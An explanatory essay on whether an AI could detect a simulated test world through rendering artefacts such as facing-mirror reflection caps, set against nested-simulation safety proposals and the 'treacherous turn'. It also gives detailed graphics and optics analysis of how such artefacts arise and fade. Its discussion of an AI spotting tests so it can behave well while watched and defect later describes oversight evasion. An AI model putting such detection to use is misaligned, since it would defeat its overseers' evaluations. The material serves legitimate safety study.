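# Testing for a simulated world with facing mirrors and other physical discrepancies

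## The mirror proposal and the debate it came from

The mirror test is a proposed way for an artificial intelligence to find out whether its world is real or simulated. The AI holds a second mirror up to a bathroom mirror and looks at how many times its image repeats. According to the proposal, the world is real if the images go on and on. A program that draws mirrors stops tracing the light after a limited number of bounces, so in a simulated bathroom the row of images would end. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong proposed the test in a few lines in December 2014, and another commenter replied in one line.

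In this discussion, a simulated world is an environment in which a program computes the observable events. A video game is one, and a universe running on a computer would be another. Base reality is the world that does not run as a program inside another world. An artefact is something an observer can notice in a simulated world that comes from how the computer produces that world and has no counterpart in the physics the program imitates. A row of reflections that ends too early would be an example.

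The exchange took place in a reading group that Katja Grace ran for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In her announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, she planned a weekly post on about half a chapter of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence. The topic for 2 December was malignant failure, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 12*, distinguished from the many cases where an AI project fails with little consequence. A malignant failure ends in human extinction, which leaves no chance to study the failure and try again.

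That finality prompted the first comment in the chain, whose writer asked whether setting an AI up in a limited, simulated environment would let people see would-be malignant failures more than once and have time to learn from them. An AI that destroyed humanity in that environment would have destroyed only some data, and the operator (whoever builds and runs the simulated world) could start again.

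The obvious problem is that an AI aware it was in a simulation could behave perfectly there and wait. According to the forum's *Reading Group* index, the group had discussed the "treacherous turn" a week earlier. This is Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending. A second commenter therefore suggested nesting many simulated worlds so that the AI would not know whether it had reached the real one: "The bottom Russian doll never knows when the series ends". The commenter did not much like this procedure but thought it among the most promising on offer.

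The mirror proposal came in a third comment, in reply to that argument. The proposer argued that an AI could find out at once where it was with very little experimenting. He or she gave bathroom mirrors as the example for the virtual worlds of the day, and said other physical phenomena would show similar discrepancies. The proposer also suggested that an AI could learn where it was by experimenting with its own electronic hardware.

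Then came the one-line reply: "That would depend on it knowing what real-world physics to expect."

The reply is correct, but the proposer had already made the same point by claiming that an AI could find out "given it has unfalsified knowledge about laws of physics". By "unfalsified", the proposer probably meant that nobody had tampered with the knowledge, so the AI would know the physics of base reality as an accurate textbook describes it. In the philosophy of science, an unfalsified theory is one that no test has yet refuted, but that meaning would make the condition useless. An AI raised in a simulated world would hold exactly the theories that tests in that world had failed to refute, and would find a short row of reflections normal. If the proposer meant untampered knowledge, the two commenters agree on the logic and differ only on how likely an AI is to have such knowledge when the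 operator chooses what it learns.

No one in the debate pointed out that the proposer had combined two claims that need different support. The first is that a missing reflection shows the world is simulated, which holds only if a decent pair of mirrors in base reality always gives a longer row of reflections than the AI sees. The second is that many reflections show the world is real, which holds only if no simulator, however well equipped, draws a long row. One better program would be enough to break this second inference, and the proposer's evidence covered only "nowadays virtual worlds", meaning those of 2014.

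Nested simulations show the difference between learning that one world was simulated and learning that the next is real. Suppose an AI moves from a world where facing mirrors showed four images to one where they show forty. It has good evidence that the old world was simulated, but it has learned only that the new one, if simulated, renders mirrors better. An AI that is waiting to turn on its makers until it is out of the simulation needs to know that the new world is real, and its evidence for that is weaker.

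### Nested simulations as a safety method

Why should many layers work better than one? A small calculation helps. Say that continued good behaviour is worth *c* to the AI wherever it is. A takeover in base reality is worth *g* and always succeeds, while an attempt inside a simulation leads the operator to shut the AI down, which is worth nothing to it. If the AI gives probability *p* to being in a simulation, turning on its makers pays only when

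(1 − *p*) × *g* > *c*.

If there is one simulated layer and one real world, indistinguishable and equally likely, *p* is 0.5, and a takeover has to be worth more than twice as much as good behaviour. With 99 simulated layers, *p* is 0.99, and a takeover has to be worth more than a hundred times as much. A test that reliably identified base reality would reduce *p* to zero there, which is the only place the deterrent matters.

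The numbers depend on the assumptions. An AI that could use all of a planet's resources might well value a takeover at more than a hundred times the alternative, and adding layers doesn't help if the AI can tell them apart. The operator also has to reward kindness to humans, and the AI has to believe this.

The following week, the reading group reached a similar idea in Bostrom's book, which he calls anthropic capture. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Anthropic capture requires only that the AI suspect it is in a simulation, whereas the scheme uses a stack of simulated worlds to give the AI that suspicion through experience.

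Others have since developed the Russian-doll idea in more detail. *Matrioshka Testing*, a post on a question-and-answer site for scientific speculation, describes a procedure for testing a new AI or a human mind copied into a computer. The operator puts it in a box that looks like reality from inside and keeps it there for a million subjective years. The operator also warns it that it might be in a simulation and that, if so, its treatment of flesh-and-blood humans will decide its fate. At the first sign of misbehaviour, the operator destroys it and makes another. Because the operator tells the AI from the start that its world may be false, the AI gains little by catching the operator in a lie, and the method depends entirely on whether the AI can work out for itself if its world is real.

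*The Reverse Basilisk*, an online essay, addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI cannot know from inside what the humans at the levels above can do. The AI may have fooled one layer of people into letting it out, but those people may themselves be part of a simulation that somebody built as a precaution, and if the AI is detected there, it will be shut down. "How could you ever know which is the base reality?" The mirror commenter had offered an answer to this question, but the essay's premise largely undermines it, because an AI that cannot know the capabilities of the people above it also cannot know how well they simulate mirrors.

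AI researchers, including some senior figures at AI laboratories, have also raised the idea, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They report this in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the version they describe, developers train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this a few times, hoping it will still be unsure whether it is in a simulation when it reaches the real world.

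Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would not be unsure for long about whether its world is real, for reasons that have little to do with optics. They argue that reality is big enough to contain a plausible account of how the AI came to exist, and that it holds far more computing power than the AI needs to run, whereas most games and simulated environments are much smaller than the AI inside them. Reality's laws are also simple enough to seem like those of a self-contained world, unlike the rules of a video game with an AI added to it. They also imagine an AI that makes a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market and sees a billion human trades follow over the next day. An operator could easily generate a billion dumb trades, they argue, but could hardly fake how a real market of human minds responds.

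These tests are better than the mirror, because an operator cannot pass them by improving one part of a graphics program. But they have the same weakness, since each identifies only the first world that is large, rich and self-explanatory, and there may be a larger world beyond it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a superintelligence might worry a little about some still larger simulation. They deny that the worry would protect anybody, since the AI would have no particular reason to think that those unknown simulators care what it does to humans. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because it applies even if the AI remains unsure whether its world is simulated. That doubt would restrain the AI only if it also had a belief about what the simulators want.

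The preprint *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", an engineered worldview for AI agents, in response to evidence that language models deceive people when the models' internal goals conflict with human ones. Unlike a bare stack of simulated worlds, a worldview can include simulators with preferences.

The 2014 thread contained one more proposal, from a commenter who thought the subject deserved a research team. The simulated world would have a built-in detector for a harmful intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly makes itself more capable in a dangerous way. If the detector found one, it would send a single bit out of the box, and the operator would shut everything down and try again with a new AI. The commenter had no idea how to build the detector, and added in an edit that the AI might predict its existence and find a way to deceive it.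 The commenter also suggested that an AI which guessed it was in a nest of simulations might try to signal to the observers outside just in case, even if it couldn't see them.

### What "inside a simulation" can mean

Whether the mirror test is possible depends on what kind of AI stands in the bathroom, which none of the commenters specified. An AI can be inside a simulation in at least three ways.

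The most familiar simulated world today is a mocked-up task for a language model, a system that reads and writes text. The model receives file listings, emails, web pages and replies from software tools, some or all of which the operator has invented. Nothing in such a setting simulates light. If the model asks to hold two mirrors face to face, it gets back a written description, and describing endless reflections takes no more computation than describing reflections that stop after four. A photograph of facing mirrors does not help much either, because somebody else chose it and the model cannot move the mirrors to check. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that current models can often detect when they are being tested. They have to do so from other evidence.

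The opposite extreme is someone who lives in a simulated universe and whose mind is also computed by the program. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) considered whether humans are in this situation. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that could run such simulations do so, or we are almost certainly living in one.

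An inhabitant of such a universe can still do the experiment with two mirrors, but no longer has the same reason to expect a discrepancy. A game stops following light early because it has to draw a picture quickly for a viewer. A program that computes the behaviour of light and glass from their laws would continue the reflections for as long as those laws predict. The inhabitant also cannot assume that the operator lacks the computing power for this. Bostrom is confident only about lower bounds on what an advanced civilisation could compute, since unknown physics might lift the limits set by current theory. The inhabitant also learned how mirrors behave from mirrors in that same universe, and so has no outside standard to compare them with.

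The philosopher Preston Greene worries that experiments to find out whether our world is an ancestor simulation might lead to its termination. Philosophers also disagree about what a positive result would mean. *Illusory World Skepticism*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, accepts his view that simulated worlds are metaphysically real, so that things in them exist even if they consist of bits. It argues, however, that such a world can still be an illusion in terms of what its inhabitants know. The mirror test bears only on what an inhabitant can know, and a short row of reflections would not make the mirrors any less real in Chalmers's sense.

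The bathroom example fits a case between these two, in which an AI controls a body in a three-dimensional world drawn by a graphics program. The AI's program runs outside that world, on ordinary hardware, and receives pictures from a virtual camera. Examples include a robot controller that learns to walk in a simulator and an AI that plays a video game from the images on the screen. In this case, the graphics program sets how many times light bounces between two mirrors, and the AI sees the result.

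Even so, the AI needs several things that the operator may not provide. It needs a camera view sharp enough to make out small, distant images. It needs two working mirrors, at least one of them movable, so that it can set them nearly parallel and facing each other, with room to look between them. It also needs control of its own body, enough time, and an operator who does not step in when it carries a mirror into the bathroom. An operator who wants to prevent the test can leave mirrors out of the world, which takes no extra computing.

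## How a rendering program draws one mirror facing another

A rendering program has to find a colour for each of the pixels, the small squares that make up a picture. Ray tracing does this by following light backwards. In a real room, light leaves a lamp and bounces around until a little of it enters an eye. If a program started at the lamp, nearly all of its computation would go to light that never reaches the viewer. A ray tracer therefore starts at the viewer and sends a straight line, called a ray, through each pixel into the scene.

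If the ray meets a matt surface such as a painted wall, the program works out how brightly the lamps light that spot and gives the pixel that colour. A mirror has hardly any colour of its own. There the program sends out a new ray, which leaves the mirror at the angle at which the old one arrived, and the pixel takes its colour from whatever the new ray meets. That may be another mirror, which calls for another ray. Programmers call the method recursive, because the procedure that finds the colour of one ray uses itself to find the colour of the next:

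```
colour(ray, depth):
    find the first surface that the ray meets
    if there is none:    return the background colour
    if it is a lamp:     return the lamp's colour
    if it is matt:       return the surface's colour under the lamps
    # only mirrors get this far
    if depth = cap:      return black
    next = the ray as the mirror reflects it
    return R × colour(next, depth + 1)
```

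For each pixel, the program counts successive reflections from a depth of 0 and follows no more than the depth cap allows. Without some stopping rule, it would never finish a pixel whose ray runs exactly at right angles between two parallel mirrors, because that ray would reflect back and forth forever. The mirror's reflectivity, *R*, is the fraction of light it returns at each reflection. With *R* = 0.9, an object seen through five reflections keeps 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of its brightness.

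The manual of POV-Ray, a free ray tracer for still images, describes the same steps. The program follows five levels of reflection by default, and if the ray has found only mirrors by then, the pixel turns black. The manual recommends raising this limit if black areas appear in a mirror. In the forum thread *Max. Reflectons in POV v3.6*, Catseye (2005), an amateur who wanted to simulate a telescope's mirrors during alignment, asked for an undocumented way to exceed the limit of five. Catseye learned that five was only the default and that the setting goes up to 256.

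### Where the row of images ends

Suppose two equal mirrors face each other 2 metres apart, and a viewer standing 1 metre from each looks into one of them. The viewer sees the second mirror reflected in the first, the first reflected inside that, and so on, each frame smaller than the last. With a depth cap of *n*, the program follows a ray through *n* reflections and paints the next mirror black. Light from that mirror would have travelled 1 + 2*n* metres to the viewer, so the black rectangle appears 1/(1 + 2*n*) times as wide as the first mirror. It is a third as wide with a cap of 1, and an eleventh as wide with POV-Ray's default cap of 5.

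The viewer's own head blocks the straight-on view, though. A ray that hits the mirror straight on returns to the viewer's face after one reflection and stops there, as it would at any matt surface. To see a long row of images, the viewer has to look past the head at a slight angle, and a slanted ray moves sideways with every crossing until it passes the edge of a mirror. A ray at 5 degrees moves 17 centimetres per crossing and leaves a mirror one metre wide after about six reflections, while a ray at 1 degree leaves after about 29. A low cap on reflections therefore spoils only a small patch near the middle of the view. An AI whose virtual camera has no visible body can look straight at that patch.

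The patch need not be black. Mental ray was a commercial renderer for film and design. According to Autodesk's *Ray Tracing*, when one of its standard reflection routines reached its reflection limit, it looked up the environment, a picture that surrounds the scene. A viewer in a windowless bathroom might then see a piece of sky at the end of the row of reflections. *Mirror reflections are rendered incorrectly when two mirrors are facing each other*, a bug report for the widely used game engine Unity, describes a fault that turns the mirror inside the reflection grey. Unity's developers reproduced the fault in five versions and closed the report as "Won't Fix".

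People who design real bathrooms also run into this problem. In *Problem Mirror Reflection*, helenrev28 complained that D5 Render, a program for architects, produced blackness and strange lights in a bathroom with mirrors on every wall. Someone replied that this is a known issue with facing mirrors. In *Rendering Question*, a similar exchange about the program iRender, Render Plus explained that it had capped reflections at three because it did not want to spend time on reflections that rarely affect a picture. It added that ten or more are often visible in mirrors.

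### The caps in current software

Epic Games' *Lumen Global Illumination and Reflections* mentions the cap in Unreal Engine, which many games run on. Lumen is the engine's system for reflections and indirect light. According to Blender's *Light Paths*, users of this free program for animation and still images can set separate caps for several kinds of bounce. Mirrors fall under the cap for glossy bounces, and Dinges (2013) recorded a new default for that cap in *Blender Git Commit Log*.

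Robots and other AI agents train in simulators such as Isaac Sim, made by the chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Rendering modes*, Isaac Sim's default mode is a fast form of path tracing, a kind of ray tracing that averages many randomly chosen light paths for each pixel. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Path-Tracing* and *Path Tracing* give the default bounce settings for a fast and a slower path tracer in the same family, though Isaac Sim may have its own. NVIDIA also documents the bounce limits of RTX Remix, a tool for adding path tracing to older games.

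| Program | Main use | Mirror reflections by default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreal Engine (Lumen) | games | 1 | Epic Games |
| NVIDIA's fast path tracer | simulation in real time | 3 | NVIDIA |
| Blender (Cycles) | animation, still images | 4, within 12 bounces of all kinds | Dinges |
| POV-Ray | still images | 5 | POV-Ray |
| NVIDIA's slower path tracer | exact images | 6, with a general limit of 4 | NVIDIA |
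| RTX Remix | older games | 10 | NVIDIA |

Users can raise these numbers, but only to 8 in Lumen and 15 in RTX Remix. NVIDIA attributes the limit of 15 to how the data carried with each ray is encoded, and 15 is the largest number that fits in four bits.

A high cap does not guarantee a long row of reflections either. In the forum post *Infinite Mirror with Lumen(5.5*, a user put an object in a cube of perfect mirrors in Unreal Engine 5.5 and set the cap to 8. The object appeared only once whatever the setting, and the mirrors became greyer with each reflection, although perfect mirrors should lose no light. In *Black geometry in mirror kaleidoscope with Lumen Reflections*, ACHEU also chose 8 and still got black shapes. Someone replied that there seems to be an internal limit below the official one. These users may have overlooked some other setting, but a simulated bathroom is drawn by the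 same program with the same settings.

The graphics interface beneath the game engine sets another limit. DirectX Raytracing is Microsoft's standard interface for tracing rays on the graphics card in Windows programs. According to Microsoft's *D3D12_RAYTRACING_PIPELINE_CONFIG*, the programmer has to declare a maximum recursion depth between 0 and 31. If the program tries to trace another ray at that maximum, the system puts the graphics device into a "removed state" and the picture is lost. The programmer therefore has to count reflections and stop tracing before exceeding the maximum. Vulkan, a rival interface that runs on more kinds of computer, lets each device set its own maximum, according to Vulkan's *Ray Tracing*.

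A Windows game can show a 32nd reflection, because the limit applies only to recursion, in which each ray waits for the result of the next. A program can follow a ray through any number of mirrors without recursion.

### Mirrors without ray tracing

The mirror proposal of December 2014 assumed that virtual worlds use ray tracing. Few games did then, because consumer graphics cards had no dedicated ray-tracing circuits until 2018. Most games drew mirrors with methods that needed less computation. These methods are still common, and most of them fail with facing mirrors even sooner than ray tracing does.

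To draw a planar reflection, the program places an imaginary second camera behind the mirror, where the viewer's mirror image would be. It draws the room from there and pastes the result into the outline of the mirror. This works perfectly for one flat mirror. If a second mirror is visible in the pasted picture, the program has to draw the whole room again from a third camera, and real-time programs usually skip this step.

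MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robot-learning research, uses a method of this kind. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, its built-in renderer approximates reflection with projections and a stencil buffer, a mask that marks which pixels belong to the mirror. Only a plane or one particular face of a box can reflect, and only the first reflective object in the scene does so. If a simulated robot held a second mirror up to the bathroom mirror, the second mirror would look like a plain coloured panel, and the robot would have no reflections to count.

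Another method that needs little computation stores six pictures of the scene, taken from one point facing up, down and to the four sides, as a cube called an environment map. To draw a shiny surface, the program calculates the direction of the reflected ray and reads the colour off the cube. Unity's *Enable reflections of reflections* covers two facing mirrors. With a bounce count of 1, every reflective object in the pictures is black, so each mirror shows a black mirror opposite. With a count of 2, the first reflection of a reflection appears, and each further level requires another round of pictures. Unity recommends a count above 1 only where reflective objects will be clearly visible.

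A single mirror is enough to expose this method. If the program takes its photographs before the simulation starts, someone who later walks into the bathroom won't appear in the mirror. Reflections of objects near the mirror also shift wrongly when the viewer moves, because the photographs were all taken from one place.

In screen-space reflection, the program first draws the room without reflections, then searches that picture, rather than a stored one, for whatever each reflected ray would hit. This takes little computation and works well for a lamp reflected in a wet street when both are in view. But a bathroom mirror reflects the viewer's face and the wall behind the viewer, and neither is in the picture. With facing mirrors, the opposite mirror is usually behind the viewer too, so the method fails at the first reflection and the program has to fill the gap with a stored picture or real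 ray tracing.

Epic Games' *Lumen Technical Details* explains that Lumen searches the screen first, then traces rays through either a simplified model of the scene or the actual triangles of its objects. For speed, it normally takes the colour at the far end of the ray from a store of ready-lit surfaces. Surfaces missing from the store look black in reflections, and so do small objects that Lumen leaves out to save time. Highlights on shiny objects can also disappear. Lumen draws reflections beyond the first only when it uses hardware ray tracing and calculates lighting afresh where the ray lands, according to the copy of Epic's help text in indxzero's *r.Lumen.Reflections.MaxBounces*.

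An AI in a world drawn with Lumen might therefore need only one mirror. It could put a small object on the shelf and compare it with its reflection. A black silhouette in the mirror would be as good a sign as a short row of images, and the AI would not have to judge dim details at the end of a tunnel of reflections.

### Stopping without a fixed number

The mirror test assumes that simulated rays always stop after a fixed number of reflections. Most rendering software sets such a limit by default, but ray tracing doesn't require it.

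The simplest alternative is a loop. The program traces one ray, notes the mirror it hit, multiplies a running product by *R* and sends the next ray from that point, until a ray hits a matt surface or a lamp. Each trace finishes before the next begins, so the recursion never goes more than one level deep. Microsoft's *DirectX Raytracing (DXR) Functional Spec* (2025) permits this, since the small program that runs for each pixel may trace any number of rays and read the result of each. The recursion limit of 31 then does not restrict the length of the row.

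A loop still needs a way to end when a ray is trapped between two mirrors. POV-Ray tracks how much a ray can still contribute to the pixel and stops when this falls below 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary picture with 24 bits per pixel can show. A ray falls below this threshold at the 8th reflection if the mirrors return half the light, and at the 53rd if they return 90 percent. The row of reflections then ends at a depth that depends on the mirrors, if the user has raised the depth cap far enough. Perfect mirrors lose no light, so the ray never falls below the threshold and POV-Ray stops at its cap.

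Path tracers often use a method called Russian roulette, which ends rays at random. Each time a ray is about to continue, the program lets it go on with probability *p*. If the ray goes on, the program divides the light that the rest of the path brings back by *p*. If the ray stops, the program counts zero. Suppose the rest of the path would bring back an amount of light *L*. The average over many tries is

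*p* × (*L*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *L*,

which is what the program would have found by always going on. The same calculation holds at every later mirror, so the average is right for paths of any length. Each ray stops after some finite number of reflections, but there is no number that all rays must stay below.

If the mirrors have *R* = 0.9 and *p* is also set to 0.9, the mirror multiplies the light by 0.9 at each reflection and the program divides it by 0.9. A ray that reaches an object therefore brings back the object's full brightness, however many reflections it went through. Deeper images are darker because fewer rays arrive from greater depths. On average, a ray trapped between the mirrors survives only nine reflections, which limits the computation.

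About 12 percent of the rays get through 20 reflections. If the program sends 100 rays per pixel, about 12 reach the 20th image on average, but the number varies by chance, so a typical pixel is about a quarter too bright or too dark. At the 50th image, only one ray in 200 arrives. About 60 percent of the pixels there receive no light and stay black, and the rest are too bright, though the average over many pixels is right. With a hundred times as many rays, the error falls to a tenth of its size.

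An observer between the mirrors would see the images get grainier with depth until the grain hid them. The row would not end at a particular reflection or in a black rectangle. Real cameras also produce grain in dim parts of a picture, so the artefact is much harder to recognise than a sharp edge. Many renderers also smooth the grain away before displaying the picture.

Perfect mirrors cause trouble here too. If *R* is 1 and *p* is 0.9, a ray that survives 50 reflections counts 194 times, and the picture gets a few very bright specks, which artists call fireflies, in an otherwise dark area. Blender has a setting that limits how bright any one ray can make a pixel, which removes the specks but leaves the deep images too dark on average.

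Blender's version of Russian roulette also has a cap. Users choose a minimum and a maximum number of bounces, and the program stops rays at random only between the two. Dinges set these to 3 and 12 in 2013. According to Blender's manual, random stopping produces the same image faster, but possibly with more noise. The reflections still end at the maximum, though the manual says the number of bounces should ideally be infinite. So it is still reasonable to look in Blender for a row of reflections that breaks off at a sharp edge. In a program that used Russian roulette without a cap, the AI might find only grain, however long it looked.

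### The cost of another reflection

Between two flat, perfect mirrors, each reflection adds one ray, so a pixel whose ray reflects *n* times needs *n* + 1 rays. Raising the cap from 5 to 50 reflections means the worst pixels need eight and a half times as many rays. Most pixels need no more than before, because their rays leave the mirrors early or never meet one.

Glass takes much more work to draw than a mirror. A shower door reflects part of the light and lets the rest through, so a ray that meets it splits in two. If every surface does this, there may be 2ⁿ rays after *n* surfaces, which is 32 after five, about a thousand after ten and more than two billion after 31. Microsoft's specification forbids one type of routine, which can run at every surface along a ray's path, from sending out new rays, because this would cause an "unreasonable explosion of work".

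A path tracer avoids this rapid growth in the number of rays by following only one of the two rays, chosen at random, and dividing its light by the probability of that choice. The average is correct for the same reason as in Russian roulette. Each surface again produces only one new ray, but the image is noisier.

The amount of drawing that planar reflections require depends on the number of mirrors. At each level, the program must redraw the whole scene for every sequence in which light can visit the mirrors. In a bathroom with mirrors on all four walls, the first level needs 4 extra drawings, the second up to 12 and the fifth up to 324, so games that draw mirrors this way rarely go past the first level, even on fast machines.

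Games also have to draw each frame in a fraction of a second. At one of Unreal Engine's higher quality settings, Lumen takes about 8 milliseconds per frame to compute all its indirect light and reflections on a current console, and Epic Games aims for 30 frames a second at that setting. An operator who simulates a world for an AI can take longer, because the AI's program can wait until the next frame is finished. A frame that took an hour to draw would look the same to the AI as one that took a thirtieth of a second.

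But training an AI can take millions of pictures, and the operator has to pay for each one. In the forum thread *Can I turn off reflection on RTX and is it affect*, an Isaac Sim user found that reflections took up almost 30 percent of the computing time. Another user recommended turning them off, and reported that this had made simulations much faster without causing any visible problem. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in Isaac Sim, has a preset for speed that turns reflections off unless the user asks for them, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring RTX Rendering Settings*. A robot trained with that preset may never have seen a working mirror, even if nobody meant to hide anything from it.

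## What two real mirrors show and when a camera can tell the difference

Real mirrors do not give an endless row of images either. A mirror returns only a fraction *R* of the light that reaches it, and it absorbs, scatters or lets through the rest. If a white card has a brightness of 1 when a viewer looks straight at it, its image has a brightness of *R* after one reflection, *R* × *R* after two, and

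*Rⁿ*

after *n*. With *R* = 0.9, the image has lost half its brightness after about seven reflections and 99 percent after 44. On paper the brightness never reaches zero. But a lamp gives off a limited number of photons each second, as Karazhov, Ryan and Booth (2011) point out in *Two mirrors and infinity*, so at some depth there is nothing left to see.

The row of images ends in both real and simulated worlds, so the test depends on how it ends. Between real mirrors, each image is darker than the one before by the same proportion, until the images are too dark for the camera to distinguish from black. A renderer with a depth cap produces the same fade but cuts it off abruptly. An observer can calculate *R* from the first few images, use it to predict how bright the next ones should be, and look for a break in the series.

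Any number below without a named source is calculated from this rule. The calculations assume a bathroom with two flat mirrors, each a metre wide, that face each other 2 metres apart, with the viewer halfway between them.

### How much light mirrors return

A bathroom mirror is a thin film of silver behind a sheet of glass. Lee and Hernández-Andrés (2004), in *Virtual tunnels and green glass*, measured such mirrors in laboratories, in homes and at the science museum in Granada, Spain. The worst reflected 80.5 percent of the light, averaged over the visible colours, and the best reflected 95.6 percent.

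The museum has two tall mirrors facing each other. Visitors look from behind one mirror through two small holes in it, so their heads don't hide the smallest images. Lee and Hernández-Andrés stood a grey card at the foot of a mirror and photographed its reflections through one of the holes. About 12 images of the card are visible in the photograph. Each further image takes two more reflections, so the light forming the last one had been reflected about 24 times. They consider 50 reflections a generous upper limit for common mirrors.

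In a short paper from the University of Leicester, Karazhov and colleagues calculated that a 60-watt bulb between mirrors with a reflectivity of 94 percent would produce about 83 images before they became fainter than the faintest star the naked eye can see. The two figures hardly conflict, because a bare bulb in a dark room is much brighter than a grey card, and an eye used to the dark can see light too faint for an ordinary photograph to record. But nobody counted the 83 images, and the calculation leaves out effects such as the change in reflectivity with angle.

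Laboratory mirrors lose far less light. Many cancel the light that would otherwise pass through by making its waves meet crest to trough, according to Live Science's *Can mirrors facing each other create infinite reflections?* Physicists rate a facing pair by its finesse, which is π/(1 − *R*) when both mirrors reflect the same fraction *R* of the light. Dividing the finesse by π gives the number of reflections after which 37 percent of the light is left. *Feedback-controlled laser fabrication of micromirror substrates* (2012) reports a finesse of 80 for a thin gold coating, which therefore reflects about 96 percent of infrared light, and more than 58,000 for a better coating. The best mirrors in *Thermal noise-limited laser stabilization to an 8 mL volume Fabry-Pérot reference cavity* (2022) reached a finesse of 1.3 million, so they lost between two and three millionths of the light at each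 reflection.

The longest storage of light between two facing mirrors used microwaves, which are light of a much longer wavelength than visible light. Kuhr, Gleyzes and colleagues (2008), in *Ultrahigh finesse Fabry-Perot superconducting resonator*, coated two curved copper mirrors with niobium and cooled them to 0.8 degrees above absolute zero, where niobium conducts electricity almost without loss. They sent in a pulse of microwaves, waited, and then shot rubidium atoms through the gap to measure how much energy remained. The energy fell to 37 percent of its initial value in 130 milliseconds. In that time the waves travelled 39,000 kilometres between mirrors less than 3 centimetres apart, reflecting about 1.4 billion times. The finesse was 4.6 billion.

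Gleyzes, Kuhr and colleagues used mirrors of this kind to follow a single photon that lasted 0.476 seconds, or some five billion reflections (*Quantum jumps of light recording the birth and death of a photon*). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a newer pair that leaves more room at the sides for laser beams (*Optically accessible high-finesse millimeter-wave resonator for cavity quantum electrodynamics with atom arrays*). Its finesse was 58 million, so 37 percent of the energy remained after about 18 million reflections.

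Closed metal chambers hold microwaves even longer, though they have no facing mirrors and no row of images. In *Three-dimensional superconducting resonators at T < 20 mK with the photon lifetime*, Romanenko, Pilipenko and colleagues (2018) measured a photon lifetime of 2 seconds and noted that chambers in particle accelerators reach tens of seconds.

Kozlowski, Wei and colleagues (2024) claim in *Design and Performance of the ALPS II Regeneration Cavity* that their two mirrors have the longest storage time of any pair for near-infrared light, which is just beyond what the eye can see. The mirrors stand 123 metres apart in a tunnel in Hamburg, as part of a search for unknown particles. The storage time of 7.17 milliseconds describes the height of the light wave. The light's power falls twice as fast, dropping to 37 percent in about 3.6 milliseconds, after some 8,800 reflections. So even the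 best mirrors in base reality produce a row of reflections that fades.

### Colour, size and spreading

A real row of images also changes colour. Glass with traces of iron absorbs less green than red or blue, and silver reflects blue poorly. The mirrors that Lee and Hernández-Andrés measured reflected yellowish green light best, so the images become greener as well as darker with depth. The rule *Rⁿ* holds for each colour separately, and deep in the row the best-reflected colour is nearly all that is left. The row therefore fades more slowly than it would if the mirrors reflected all colours equally. For the worst of the museum's mirrors, Lee and Hernández-Andrés calculated that 50 reflections cut the light by a factor of 11,620, averaged over all colours. If that mirror reflected 80.5 percent of every colour, the factor would be about 51,000.

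A renderer that uses one value of *R* for red, green and blue draws a row of reflections that darkens without turning green. An AI could notice this after a dozen reflections, well before they became too dark to see. The operator can fix it by setting a separate value for each color.

The images also shrink with depth. After 52 reflections, a metre-wide mirror looks about as wide as the full moon. The images become too dim for a human eye to see before they become too small to make out.

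A virtual camera may be too coarse to tell the difference. Suppose it has a 90-degree view and produces images 256 pixels wide. From the ninth reflection on, each mirror frame is less than a pixel narrower than the last, so the AI can no longer count frames. It can still measure how dark the middle of the image is. With a depth cap of 12, the black rectangle there is 5 pixels wide, and with a cap of 64 it is a single pixel. An operator can therefore hide much of the evidence by giving the AI a coarse camera, even without changing the depth cap.

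Diffraction, the spreading of waves, matters only for very good or very small mirrors. Light from a flat mirror of width *w* starts to spread beyond the edges of the opposite mirror after travelling roughly *w*²/λ, where λ is the wavelength. For green light and metre-wide mirrors 2 metres apart, that distance is 1,800 kilometres, or 900,000 reflections, and household mirrors absorb all the light long before then. Kuhr and colleagues used mirrors 5 centimetres wide and waves 6 millimetres long. Between flat mirrors of that size, the waves would have spread past the edges after about 15 crossings. Their mirrors were curved, which refocuses the waves at each reflection, but Kuhr and colleagues still attributed most of the remaining loss to waves that spill past the edges or scatter off bumps about 10 nanometres high.

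### How many reflections a camera can see

A camera's dynamic range *D* is the ratio between the brightest signal it can record and the faintest step it can tell apart. If the white card just reaches the top of that range, its image stays visible as long as

*Rⁿ* ≥ 1/*D*.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln *R* ≥ −ln *D*. Since *R* is below 1, ln *R* is negative, and dividing by it turns the inequality round. The last visible reflection is therefore

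*n* = ln *D* / (−ln *R*),

rounded down. An ordinary digital picture stores each colour in eight bits, which gives 255 steps above black. With *D* = 255 and *R* = 0.90, the formula gives 5.54/0.105, so 52 reflections are visible.

If the program has a depth cap of 12, the series stops when the images still have 28 percent of full brightness. The AI sees an obvious black center surrounded by fairly bright frames. A cap of 64 stops the series at 0.12 percent, which is below the smallest brightness step of 0.39 percent, so the picture is already black there and the cap doesn't change it.

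A camera that stores 14 bits per colour, as many good ones do, has 16,383 brightness steps and can record 92 reflections. The cap of 64 is visible again in its images, as a drop from about 19 steps to zero. Real cameras usually record fewer reflections because electronic noise hides the lowest steps.

| Mirror | *R* | Visible reflections, 8 bits (calculated) | Visible reflections, 14 bits (calculated) | Source for *R* |
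|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst museum mirror | 80.5% | 25 | 44 | Lee and Hernández-Andrés |
| Worked example | 90% | 52 | 92 | assumed |
| Best household mirror | 95.6% | 123 | 215 | Lee and Hernández-Andrés |
| Better example | 99% | 551 | 965 | assumed |
| Layered coating, infrared | 99.995% | 111,000 | 194,000 | *Feedback-controlled laser fabrication of micromirror substrates* |
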